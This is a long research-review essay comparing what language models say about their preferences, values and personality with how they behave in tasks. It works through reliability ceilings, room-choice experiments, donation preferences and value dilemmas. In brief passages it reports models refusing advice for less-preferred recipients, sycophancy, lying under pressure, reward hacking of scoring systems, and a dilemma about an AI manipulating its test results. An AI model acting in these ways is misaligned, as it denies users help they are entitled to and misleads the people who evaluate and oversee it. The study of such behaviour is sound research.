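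The team classed risk-taking with the behaviour that the conversation drives and honesty with the behaviour that training fixes, but the two don't fit this distinction neatly, because behaviour was about equally consistent on both (0.41 and 0.45). The average number of cards was 8.9 without a questionnaire, 8.1 after the questionnaire about avoiding losses, and 18.9 after the one about seeking gains. Models seem to have been cautious by default, and only the questionnaire about gains changed their behaviour much.

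### A harder test for behaviour than for speech

The two columns of consistency figures come from different tests. In the shared conversation, the questionnaire came first, so the model was given the same text when answering it as in a separate conversation. The self-report figures therefore measure only how consistent the answers were when the same questions were repeated, while the behaviour figures also reflect the effect of removing the questionnaire from the conversation.

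This matters most for sycophancy, where a consistency of -0.02 shows that the questionnaire changed the behaviour, but not that the behaviour is erratic. A model might defer in the same dilemmas in every fresh conversation. To compare sycophantic behaviour fairly with speech, researchers could repeat the task in two fresh conversations, or give the questionnaire after the task and see whether the answers change.

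In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) uses "test-retest reliability" for consistency when a question is repeated and "parallel-forms reliability" for consistency when it is reworded. The self-report figures measure a kind of test-retest reliability, and the study has no parallel-forms figures for speech or behaviour. The three system prompts differed in wording (one was blank, one told the model it was a helpful assistant and one told it to respond to instructions), but each comparison used the same system prompt on both sides.

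A correlation can also be low because answers barely vary. If a model rates its intention at about 5 under every combination of temperature, seed and system prompt, the small differences that remain are mostly chance and won't recur in the second setting. The correlation of 0.23 for risk may be low partly because the answers varied too little.

The opposite can happen because the team's main analysis scored behaviour by how well it fitted the policy in the questionnaire. Suppose a model's bias is always about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores about 0.1 for the policy of categorising without bias and 0.9 for the policy of going with intuition. In both settings, the scores then cluster near 0.1 and 0.9. If chance moves the scores within each cluster by about 0.05, the correlation between the settings is still 0.98.

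If the consistency figures use these scores, the 0.98 for implicit bias shows that models were strongly biased in both settings, but not that smaller differences in bias recurred. The same scoring could explain why sycophantic behaviour had a consistency as low as -0.96 in Qwen3 235B. A model that rarely defers after a questionnaire but usually defers without one fits opposite policies in the two settings, which pushes the correlation towards -1. The self-reports could have a similar problem, since a model that always rates one policy above the other will look consistent even if its exact ratings vary at random.

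The average levels of behaviour avoid this difficulty and support part of the team's conclusion. Bias was about equally strong with and without a questionnaire, while sycophancy changed a great deal. It is much less certain whether risk-taking is steadier than what models say about risk.

### How unsteadiness limits a match

If speech or behaviour is unsteady, it also limits how closely the two can match. Suppose a self-report *X* is the sum of a stable part *T* and a random error *e*. Its reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part:

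$$\rho_X=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Two repeats of the questionnaire share *T* but have separate errors, so their covariance is Var(*T*) and their correlation is $\rho_X$. This is why researchers can estimate reliability by repeating a test. Behaviour *Y* likewise has a stable part *U* and a reliability $\rho_Y$. The errors in *X* and *Y* are independent of each other and of the stable parts, so only the stable parts contribute to the covariance between speech and behaviour:

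$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathrm{Cov}(T,U)=r_{TU}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)\,\mathrm{Var}(U)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviations of *X* and *Y* gives the correlation that researchers observe:

$$r_{XY}=r_{TU}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

The correlation between the stable parts, $r_{TU}$, is between -1 and 1, so the size of the observed correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y}$, even if a model's words and actions match perfectly apart from the noise. Using the consistency figures as rough reliabilities, the ceiling for honesty is √(0.81 × 0.45), or about 0.60.

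The table compares these ceilings with the correlations between self-reports and behaviour. The self-report is attitude for honesty and intention for the other subjects.

| Subject | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Implicit bias | -0.59 | -0.66 | 0.71 |
| Risk | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
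| Sycophancy | 0.47 | -0.07 | None |

For honesty and implicit bias, the observed correlations are close to the maximum that the measurements allow. For risk, even a perfect match would have produced a correlation of only about 0.31, so the observed 0.12 is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it appears. No usable maximum can be calculated for sycophancy because the measured consistency of sycophantic behaviour was slightly negative.

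Models' self-reports still matched their behaviour across conversations for honesty, but not for risk. A simpler explanation than the one the researchers give is that the correlation for risk had a low ceiling, much of it due to the self-reports, which were less consistent than the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the results differ because models that report being more honest also behave more honestly, while models barely differ in what they say about risk. But they calculated the correlations within each model, which removes differences between models.

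The ceilings are only approximate, partly because they combine averages over models that behaved very differently. For honesty, the correlation in separate conversations was 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B and 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, but no more than 0.15 for seven of the other models. The first three exceeded the average ceiling of 0.60, which would be possible if they were much more consistent than the rest. The behaviour figures reflect the removal of the questionnaire as well as random error, so the true ceilings may be higher.

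Unreliable self-descriptions can't explain every poor match between models' words and actions. In the study by Contreras, models described themselves very consistently, but only their descriptions of their own verbosity came close to human ratings of their writing. The correlation for verbosity was 0.40, or 71% of its ceiling.

### What the correlations say about honesty and bias

For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the correlations between reported intentions and actions in a shared conversation come mainly from differences between the two policies. The results form one cluster for each policy, with little relationship inside the clusters. Risk was the only subject where models that reported a stronger intention also tended to act on it more under the same policy.

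Kocielnik and colleagues compare the negative correlation for implicit bias to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing it more. A simpler explanation is that the models endorse unbiased categorisation but give biased answers anyway. Their behaviour then matches the policy they endorse less, which produces a negative correlation even if their stated intention has no effect on the bias. When the team instead compared changes in raw bias with changes in intention between the two policies, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.16.

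The type of questionnaire also mattered. In a shared conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 for the three subjects other than implicit bias, similar to the correlation between intentions and behaviour in studies of people. The Big Five inventory, a standard questionnaire about broad traits such as agreeableness, predicted almost nothing, and its highest correlation for any of those subjects was 0.07.

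When words and actions came from separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between the two with all four subjects combined. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 to -0.14, so the match between its words and actions had depended mostly on having both in the same text.

The team then tried to give the models a more stable identity by assigning each of them 30 characters in turn, such as a retired businessman or a football coach. This made the self-reports steadier, with the consistency of stated intentions between the settings rising from 0.53 to 0.67. Behaviour did not become steadier in the same way. The correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38, and the one for sycophancy rose only from -0.07 to 0.09. No model whose words had stopped matching its actions regained the match, so steadier self-reports are not necessarily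 a better guide to behaviour.

### Favourite topics and a choice of rooms

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) also compared what three Claude models said they like to talk about with what they chose to read. The study was part of research into whether AI systems have a welfare that researchers could measure.

To find the models' stated preferences, researchers asked each model for a topic 100 times with each of three prompts. Two of the prompts were near paraphrases. Both asked what the model would most like to talk about or work on, one "if you could select anything" and the other "if given complete freedom". "Consciousness" was a keyword in Claude Sonnet 4's replies 80 times with one wording and 79 with the other. In Claude Opus 4's replies it fell from 74 to 49, though it stayed among the top two keywords. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was less steady, with its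 top keyword changing from "AI" to "creativity" and mentions of AI falling from 78 to 39.

Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms of 20 letters each. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The model toured all four rooms before choosing where to go and which letters to read. In some sessions, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In others, the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. The table shows the average share of the letters each model read that came from its favourite room, over ten sessions. A model with no preference would average about 25%.

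| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, the behaviour of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 matched their stated preferences. Opus 4 partly kept its preference when coins were at stake, but Sonnet 4 mostly lost it. Sonnet 3.7's behaviour showed no preference even without coins. This may be because its stated preferences had changed with the wording, so the researchers could have filled the room with topics it didn't especially favour.

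When the criticism room paid most, Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 letters there and 2.5 in its favourite room, and Sonnet 3.7 read 5.8 and 2.3. Some models also went in and out of a room just to collect coins, without reading anything. The stated preferences could still be true, because a person might also leave an interesting conversation for a well-paid one. Nobody told the models what the coins were for, so it is hard to say how strong the temptation was.

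Behaviour also varied between sessions that differed only in the random order of the rooms and letters. Without coins, the share of letters from the favourite room ranged from 25% to 56% across Opus 4 sessions and from 31% to 77% across Sonnet 4 sessions, so a single session would have been a poor guide to either model's preference.

### A wellbeing scale with distractions

In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave a wellbeing questionnaire to the same three models and to Hermes 3.1 70B, a version of Llama. Its 42 items cover topics such as autonomy and purpose in life, and total scores can range from 42 to 294. The models answered each item in a separate conversation and completed the questionnaire 20 times under each condition.

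The researchers kept the wording of the items and added something else to the prompt, though they describe the prompts as equivalent in meaning. The model had to put its answer in a block of computer code, end each sentence with a mathematical symbol, or add a flower emoji after every word. In a fourth condition, it first rated a fictional conversation between two anxious friends, and in a fifth, it was told to dislike cats. The table shows the average scores.

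| Addition to the prompt | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 170 | 210 | 161 |
| Code block | 204 | 191 | 213 | 165 |
| Mathematical symbols | 194 | 172 | 194 | 173 |
| Flower emojis | 199 | 175 | Mostly refused | 183 |
| Fictional conversation | 199 | 202 | 253 | 167 |
| Dislike of cats | 195 | 198 | 236 | 155 |

Repeating the original prompt barely changed the scores, which had a standard deviation of 4 to 9 points, depending on the model. But the fictional conversation raised Sonnet 3.7's score by 43 points, or about one point per item on a seven-point scale, and every addition raised Opus 4's score by at least 16 points. The answers therefore depended heavily on parts of the prompt unrelated to the questions.

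Some of these additions could affect a person too, since reading about other people's anxieties might change how someone rates their own life. The code block is a cleaner test because a format for the answer gives no reason to report more or less purpose in life. It still shifted both Claude 4 models' scores by 20 points or more.

The researchers didn't make matching changes to the room task, so the study can't show whether the models' choices of rooms were steadier than their questionnaire answers. But while setting up the task, they tried two small additions for Sonnet 3.7, which tended to stop early because it concluded it had read everything. When they told it how many of a room's 20 letters it had read, it finished every letter in a room before moving on. When they told it there were 80 letters in total, it treated this as an instruction to read them all. They dropped both additions.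 These gave the model new information, so they weren't rewordings, but they show that its behaviour in the building could also depend on a single sentence.

### Studies that change only one side

No published study seems to have applied the same rewordings to both direct questions and matching tasks. Some researchers have reworded only the questions, and others only the tasks.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* gave 17 models and 150 Americans original and reworded versions of questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models were about as consistent as people, by a lenient standard under which a model failed only if its consistency was unusually low for a person. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more than rewording did. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items after the reversal. The models also wrote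 reference letters, recommended places to live and gave advice, but the study doesn't report rewording these tasks.

Li and colleagues reworded their dilemmas about protecting a living being or an object, but not a direct question about the same values.

Mahajan and colleagues changed the answer format instead of the wording. They allowed neutral replies both in direct questions about values, which tested the models' words, and in dilemmas, which tested their actions. In the direct questions, this removed weak preferences and left a ranking that better matched the models' forced choices. In the dilemmas, many models gave so few clear answers that the comparison with their stated values became unreliable.

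Other studies changed the situation, which is a harder test than rewording. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared models' behaviour when they made decisions for themselves, gave advice and carried out tasks. Behaviour was fairly steady across these settings, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the behaviour profiles. But it did change with the model's role, as the correlation was 0.89 between two kinds of advice and 0.63 between the models' own decisions and their work on tasks.

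Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found much less steadiness when they measured behaviour again in newly written scenarios. They used nine tests, including tests of sycophancy and lying under pressure, and compared how often each model behaved in a certain way under different conditions. For sycophancy, they compared subject areas in which a model often gave up a correct answer with those in which it rarely did. The correlation between the original tests and the new scenarios averaged 0.14, ranging from -0.15 for exploiting flaws in a scoring system to 0.56 for harmful actions by AI agents.

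Models' predictions of their own behaviour were reliable in the same study, in that two halves of the predictions agreed. But the predictions were only compared with each other, while behaviour had to carry over to scenarios that might not have tested quite the same thing, so the difference doesn't show that speech is steadier than action. Blandfort and Pawar also estimated a noise ceiling for every model and test, and left out cases in which behaviour was too noisy or too uniform to predict. Random error in the original measurements therefore can't explain most of the weak correlation.

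### What an equal test would need

Researchers could test words and actions equally on the petrol car ban by putting the original statement, its passive form and its negation into both a direct question and a request for a letter, with the request not saying which side to take. They would repeat each version often enough to separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. Scorers who hadn't seen the requests would then rate the letters on the same seven-point scale the model used for its direct answers.

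The negation would reveal a model that writes in favour of whatever a user mentions. Researchers would also have to report how often the letters and the direct answers each took a clear stance, because balanced letters could otherwise look steadier than firm answers.

Such a test would be affordable. The English policy statements that Huang and colleagues used, with their grammatical rewrites and reversals, come to about 1,500 sentences. Thirty letters per sentence would make about 45,000 per model, far fewer than *IssueBench* used.

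## Whether stated answers predict what a model does

A model's answers and actions can each be steady and still disagree. Suppose a model answers in favour of a petrol car ban however the question is worded, but opposes the ban in every letter it drafts. Someone relying on the answers would wrongly expect the letters to support the ban. Steadiness is therefore not enough for answers to predict actions, though some is necessary, because erratic measurements can't predict each other well.

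Studies of personality and broad values mostly find that models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour poorly. Studies of narrower preferences, such as which leisure activity a model rates highest, often find that stated preferences closely match behaviour, at least when the behaviour is a choice or a piece of advice.

### Personality scores and advice

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour and pursue goals. The models then did tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy and two aspects of honesty. Research on people suggests how the questionnaire scores should relate to behaviour in the tasks, for example that people with more self-regulation take fewer risks.

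Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

These results don't show that words and behaviour were unrelated. If the two had been unrelated, only about 5% of the links between them should have been significant at the usual threshold. If some model played more boldly when it described itself as more careful, a researcher who knew this could still use its self-descriptions to predict its play, or the reverse, even though people show the opposite pattern.

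The comparisons were also between runs of the same model with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts. Han and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced the variation in self-reports by 40 to 45%, which left less variation to correlate with behaviour.

Another experiment avoided this problem by deliberately changing the self-reports. Giving models an agreeable persona greatly increased their self-reported agreeableness, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed their questionnaire answers but not their risk-taking.

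Broad traits may be too general to predict what a model does in a particular card game or dilemma. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) linked traits to situations more directly by turning 155 statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice. In one, the user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged this scenario preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. The 25 models in the study answered in free text, and another model matched each reply to one of two actions.

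The team compared this advice with the models' self-reports using only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a model may reasonably depart from its usual tendency when one option is plainly better. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

This contrast is weaker than it looks, because a self-rating in the middle of the scale doesn't mean that a model will give impulsive advice in half of the scenarios. The human judges were also divided, with at least 30% choosing the impulsive action in each scenario, and many of them might call themselves careful too. Better evidence of a gap is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

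The models' advice didn't match their self-descriptions, and erratic answers can't explain the mismatch. Even when people were evenly split on a scenario, a model's 20 answers to it agreed more than 90% of the time on average.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games that set a player's own gain against the common good. Models favoured their own payoff more than their answers in separate preference tests implied. According to the paper, a choice can also reflect poor decision-making, so a model may hold a value and still fail to work out which move serves it.

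### Priorities inferred from decisions

Researchers can look for the priorities that would explain a model's decisions, instead of starting from a questionnaire. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using four medical tasks, such as detecting diabetes or heart disease. For each patient, a model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate prompts, it estimated the probability of illness and stated how bad each kind of mistake would be.

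Let *p* be the probability of illness, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing an illness. Diagnosing illness has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and ruling it out has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Leaving deferral aside, diagnosing illness is the cheaper choice when

$$p>\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

A model that rates a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose illness whenever the probability is above 20%. If it does so only above 50%, it is acting as if the two mistakes were equally bad. The team looked for the penalties for each mistake and for deferring that best explained all of a model's decisions. The table shows how many decisions each set of penalties matched.

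| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the team chose them to fit these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some tasks, which a very low cost of deferring can explain. Still, the costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning matched fewer of its decisions than picking one of the three actions at random, which would match a third.

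When the team added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the model deferred less and the inferred costs changed substantially, although the facts about the patient were the same. A preference inferred from behaviour can therefore depend on the prompt, just as a stated one can.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to explain a decision as they made it. Four families of models, each with and without reasoning, chose between two options, such as two drugs, and named the attribute that mattered most. The options had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems:

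$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)}=\beta_0+\sum_f\beta_f d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on attribute *f*, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose drug A is two levels better on efficacy, which has a weight of 1.5, and one level worse on safety, which has a weight of 2. Efficacy adds 3 to the score for A and safety subtracts 2, so the regression predicts A, with efficacy as the main reason, even though each level of safety counts for more.

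On 100 new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred main reason only 61.0% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the method. When the regression predicted the wrong option, the main reason it inferred supported that option, while the model would normally name an attribute that supported its actual choice. If the two never match in these cases, they match in about 76% of the rest (61.0/80.4).

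Near ties between attributes explain some of the other mismatches. Freedman and Toni also inferred which attribute was the main reason for the model's choice. The model named a different attribute 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest in importance, but only 11% of the time in the quarter with the clearest leading attribute.

The researchers then took 314 cases in which the two reasons differed and removed one attribute at a time from the descriptions. Removing the reason inferred by the regression changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the reason the model gave changed it in 36%. The regression was therefore better at identifying which attributes affected the choice, but the models' explanations were still somewhat informative. When the descriptions included an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, models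 named it in no more than 0.3% of cases.

### Where stated preferences do predict behaviour

Some of the clearest evidence against a general gap between what models say and what they do comes from a task in which a model's preferences should have had no effect. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In a new conversation, they posed as a group of friends and asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. Both measures were averaged over five equivalent prompts, so the match didn't depend on a single phrasing.

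The correlation fell to 0.53 when GPT-5.5 could use the digits of a clock as a source of randomness. The model often assigned meanings to the digits only after reading them. With a virtual coin, the correlation was 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting, so a model can do a task without its preferences affecting the result. The ratings were highly correlated with scores for how good something is for the user, so they may partly reflect a model's judgment of user benefit.

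*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated motivation matched their choices between tasks they then had to do. Models first rated their motivation for each task in separate sessions, and were later offered each pair of tasks twice. When a model chose the same task both times, that task had the higher rating. When it switched, the two ratings didn't differ significantly, so the ratings also reflected the lack of a firm preference.

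Choosing something is still close to saying you prefer it. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour further removed from the original question. They asked five leading models to state their preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, then measured several kinds of behaviour in separate conversations. The table uses Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree.

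| Behaviour | Correlation with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing more often to advise on less-preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly to win money for a recipient | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, -0.24 in one, not significant in two |
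| Completing complex tasks as an agent | No detectable effect |

Asking for advice nearly repeated the preference question, since a model that preferred one charity only had to recommend it. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are stronger evidence because the models were not told to refuse. Their reasons for refusing also differed, with three of the models saying that the decision was a personal one in 51 to 61% of refusals for the least-preferred quarter of recipients and in 96 to 99% for the most-preferred quarter.

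Slama and colleagues found that the two models that favoured preferred recipients answered reading questions more accurately for them, but by less than 1 percentage point. The researchers could detect such small differences because each model answered thousands of questions for every recipient. Tests of AI agents usually have far fewer tasks, so an effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed in them.

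The stated preferences could still be true even though they had no measured effect on performance. A lawyer can like one client more than another and work equally hard for both, and developers train models to be helpful whoever benefits. But the result does mean that a model's preferences are little help in predicting how well it will do a job.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this more directly by telling models that good work would bring about an outcome they had said they preferred. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese. Three other models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. The work was no better for preferred outcomes than for less-preferred ones. *do llms have desires*, a post about the experiment, notes that even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the work.

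A plain instruction to try harder improved all four kinds of work, so the models hadn't already been doing their best. Harmful outcomes, such as funding for biological weapons, made the work worse in the same kind of prompt. This makes it less likely that the models ignored the other outcomes because they recognised the competition as fictional. In an exploratory test, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Preferences may therefore affect a model's effort in some tasks, but nobody has shown that they do so generally.

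These results conflict less with the personality studies than they seem to, because the comparisons are different. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked whether models that describe themselves as more impulsive than other models also give more impulsive advice. Slama and colleagues asked whether a single model's ranking of many recipients predicts how it treats them. The second prediction is easier because a model's opinions of 72 recipients can differ widely, while most models describe their own character in similar, flattering terms.

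The stated answer and the behaviour also concerned the same recipient or activity, whereas a trait such as agreeableness covers many situations. The model matters too. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used models' probability estimates to predict their decisions, and their decisions to predict their estimates, and found that more capable models were more coherent across settings.

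### Sixteen values in 3,000 dilemmas

Broad values are a harder case, and the apparent gap between words and actions depends heavily on whether a model may decline to choose. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, developed a widely used method called LitmusValues. It ranks 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, which the team drew from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. The ranking takes four steps:

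1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions. In one, another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt promising trials for dying patients.
2. Claude also lists the values that support each action.
3. The model being tested chooses an action in each of 3,000 dilemmas. Every choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other.
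4. The wins and losses give each value an Elo rating, and the ratings give it a rank from 1 to 16.

To get the stated ranking, the team asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to state a preference between every pair of values, using five different questions. The rank correlation between stated values and choices was -0.12 for GPT-4o and -0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their answers and first in their choices. With only 16 values, a correlation has to be at least about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant, so these figures show no match between the two rankings but don't establish that one is the reverse of the other.

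Chiu and colleagues also report that models' choices were more consistent than their stated answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance. For Claude it was 0.76 for choices and 0.55 for stated answers, and for GPT-4o it was 0.69 and 0.63. These figures don't directly support the idea that actions are steadier than words, because they come from different tests. The test of stated answers measured consistency across five differently worded questions, while the test of choices measured consistency across settings such as healthcare and education.

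The five questions weren't close paraphrases either. One asked which value was more important to uphold, and another asked which value the model acted on "in practice". A person could sensibly answer these two differently. The study therefore doesn't show whether rewording the dilemmas would change the choices less than changing the question changed the stated answers.

Mahajan and colleagues applied the method to 24 models, both with and without the option of a neutral reply.

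| Stated question | Dilemma | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Much higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

In all three versions, the team left out any neutral replies and ranked the values using only the clear answers.

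An example shows why this can improve the stated ranking. Each value is compared with 15 others. Suppose a model clearly prefers privacy to four of them, and the other 11 comparisons are near-ties. It clearly prefers four values to learning, and learning's other 11 comparisons are also near-ties. If the model has to choose, something as slight as the sound of a word can decide a near-tie. Privacy might then win three of its near-ties, while learning wins eight. That gives privacy seven wins out of 15 and learning eight, so learning ranks higher.

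If the model can give a neutral answer, the near-ties no longer count. Privacy wins all four of its remaining comparisons and learning loses all four of its own, so privacy now ranks far above learning. If the same strong preferences also decide the dilemmas, the two rankings will agree more closely than before.

This works only while enough clear answers remain. Asking five questions about every pair of the 16 values, in both orders, gives 1,200 comparisons, or 150 for each value. Even if half of the replies are neutral, each value still has an average of 75 clear comparisons. Some models, however, stayed neutral in almost all of the dilemmas. If a model is neutral in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices remain for ranking the 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a ranking could still be based on as few as 30 choices.

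A ranking based on so few choices is mostly chance, and a random ranking has an average correlation of zero with any other. With 16 values, a single model's correlation would typically be about 0.26 above or below zero, so some negative results are expected. The few dilemmas that still get a clear answer may also be unusual, for instance because one action is plainly worse. A correlation near zero in this version therefore doesn't show that a model acts against its stated values.

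The correlation of 0.7 measures how well the preferences a model states without being forced match its forced choices. It leaves out the weaker preferences that the method removes. Part of the improvement may come from rewording. When Mahajan and colleagues added the neutral options, they also used new questions, which asked which value should take priority when two values conflict. This is closer to what happens in a dilemma than asking which value is more important. Researchers could isolate the effect of neutrality by forcing a choice on the new questions and then dropping the pairs on which the model had stayed neutral.

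The team also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions and telling it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. This rarely improved the match and often made it worse, including in all the Claude models. The models may not have followed the instruction, but the scoring method could also explain the result. Each action can have several values behind it, and the scoring counts them all as winning or losing together, so even a model that followed its ranking exactly might not reproduce that ranking in its scores. Simulating such a model would show how high the correlation could go.

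These results weaken the claim that behaviour reveals a firm stance. When models had to choose between two options, the method produced a complete ranking of 16 values for every model. But when they could stay neutral, versions of Mistral 3 8B did so in nearly all the dilemmas, and Gemma 3 4B called the two options equal about 70% of the time. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still usually chose one. All these models look equally committed in the forced rankings.

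A model that gives neutral answers to the dilemmas isn't necessarily indifferent, and might do the same thing every time it faced such a situation at work. In the dilemmas, it can answer that it depends without any consequences. An AI system that really discovered manipulated test results would have to report them, ask somebody what to do or carry on, and carrying on would also have consequences.

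## Reasons why actions might be steadier than words, and reasons against

Nobody has shown that models' actions are generally steadier than their words, but there are reasons to expect it. A direct question may trigger trained caution or hint at the approved answer, and it leaves out details that a task would specify. However, actions could look steadier than they are because behavioural scores often average many trials or come from forced choices. In people, psychologists have mostly found that questionnaires give more repeatable results than behavioural tasks.

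### Caution that depends on the request

Developers train models to be careful about giving opinions. If some wordings of a question trigger this caution and others don't, a model will take a side in one reply and give a neutral overview in the next. A request for a letter isn't a request for the model's opinion, so it may not trigger the caution. If so, rewording should mostly switch stated answers between taking a side and staying neutral, and should change letters less.

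Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, measured how strongly the framing of a question affects whether a model takes a stance. They gave eight models 104 questions, ranging from policy disputes to textbook facts, in five framings each. Two other models then labelled each sentence of the replies as reporting facts or other people's views (*A*), expressing the speaker's own stance (*B*), or filler. If the two disagreed, the sentence counted as filler. The stance density of a reply is

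$$\mathrm{SCD}=\frac{n_B}{n_A+n_B}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of sentences with each label. A reply with six reporting sentences and four that take a position scores 0.4.

| Framing | Stance density |
|---|---|
| Asks for the model's "take" | 0.27 to 0.48 in most models |
| Asks what experts generally hold | Near zero |
| Asks for the model's "personal position" | Highest overall |
| Asks for help mapping the range of opinions | Near zero |
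| User calls the answer "fairly clear-cut" and asks if the model agrees | Nearly as high, and higher in several models |

The size of the change varied greatly between models. Asking for the model's own position instead of the experts' view raised the density by 0.55 in Gemma 3 27B but by only 0.09 in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These framings ask for different things, so they aren't paraphrases. A model asked for the range of opinions is right to leave out its own view, and Liu and Ren count this shift as desirable. The study therefore shows that changing the request can change whether a model states a stance, but not that rewording the same request would. Liu and Ren also collected only one reply per prompt and had no human labels to check the judges against.

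The effect of the confident user is also hard to interpret, because the user calls the issue clear-cut without saying what the answer is. Asked about the role of experts in policy, GLM-5 replied that it disagreed that the issue was clear-cut. Its stance density rose from 0.375 with the neutral framing to 0.6, but part of that stance was about how settled the question is rather than about the role of experts.

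The main objection is that a task is also a request, and can trigger the same caution. Asking for a briefing on the petrol car ban is like asking for the range of opinions, while asking for a letter to the council is like asking for a position, so changing "letter" to "briefing" could remove the stance. Models also decline tasks, as they did when Slama and colleagues asked for advice on donations. In addition, caution makes a model's words steadier if it always declines to give an opinion.

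### Items that give away what they measure

A personality questionnaire may ask people whether they have "a forgiving nature". Both the trait being measured and the better-sounding answer are obvious. A model can also show agreeableness when a user asks whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, but it is much less obvious that the question tests that trait. If models recognise questionnaire items and give the better-sounding answer, their answers should agree with each other but be a poor guide to their behaviour.

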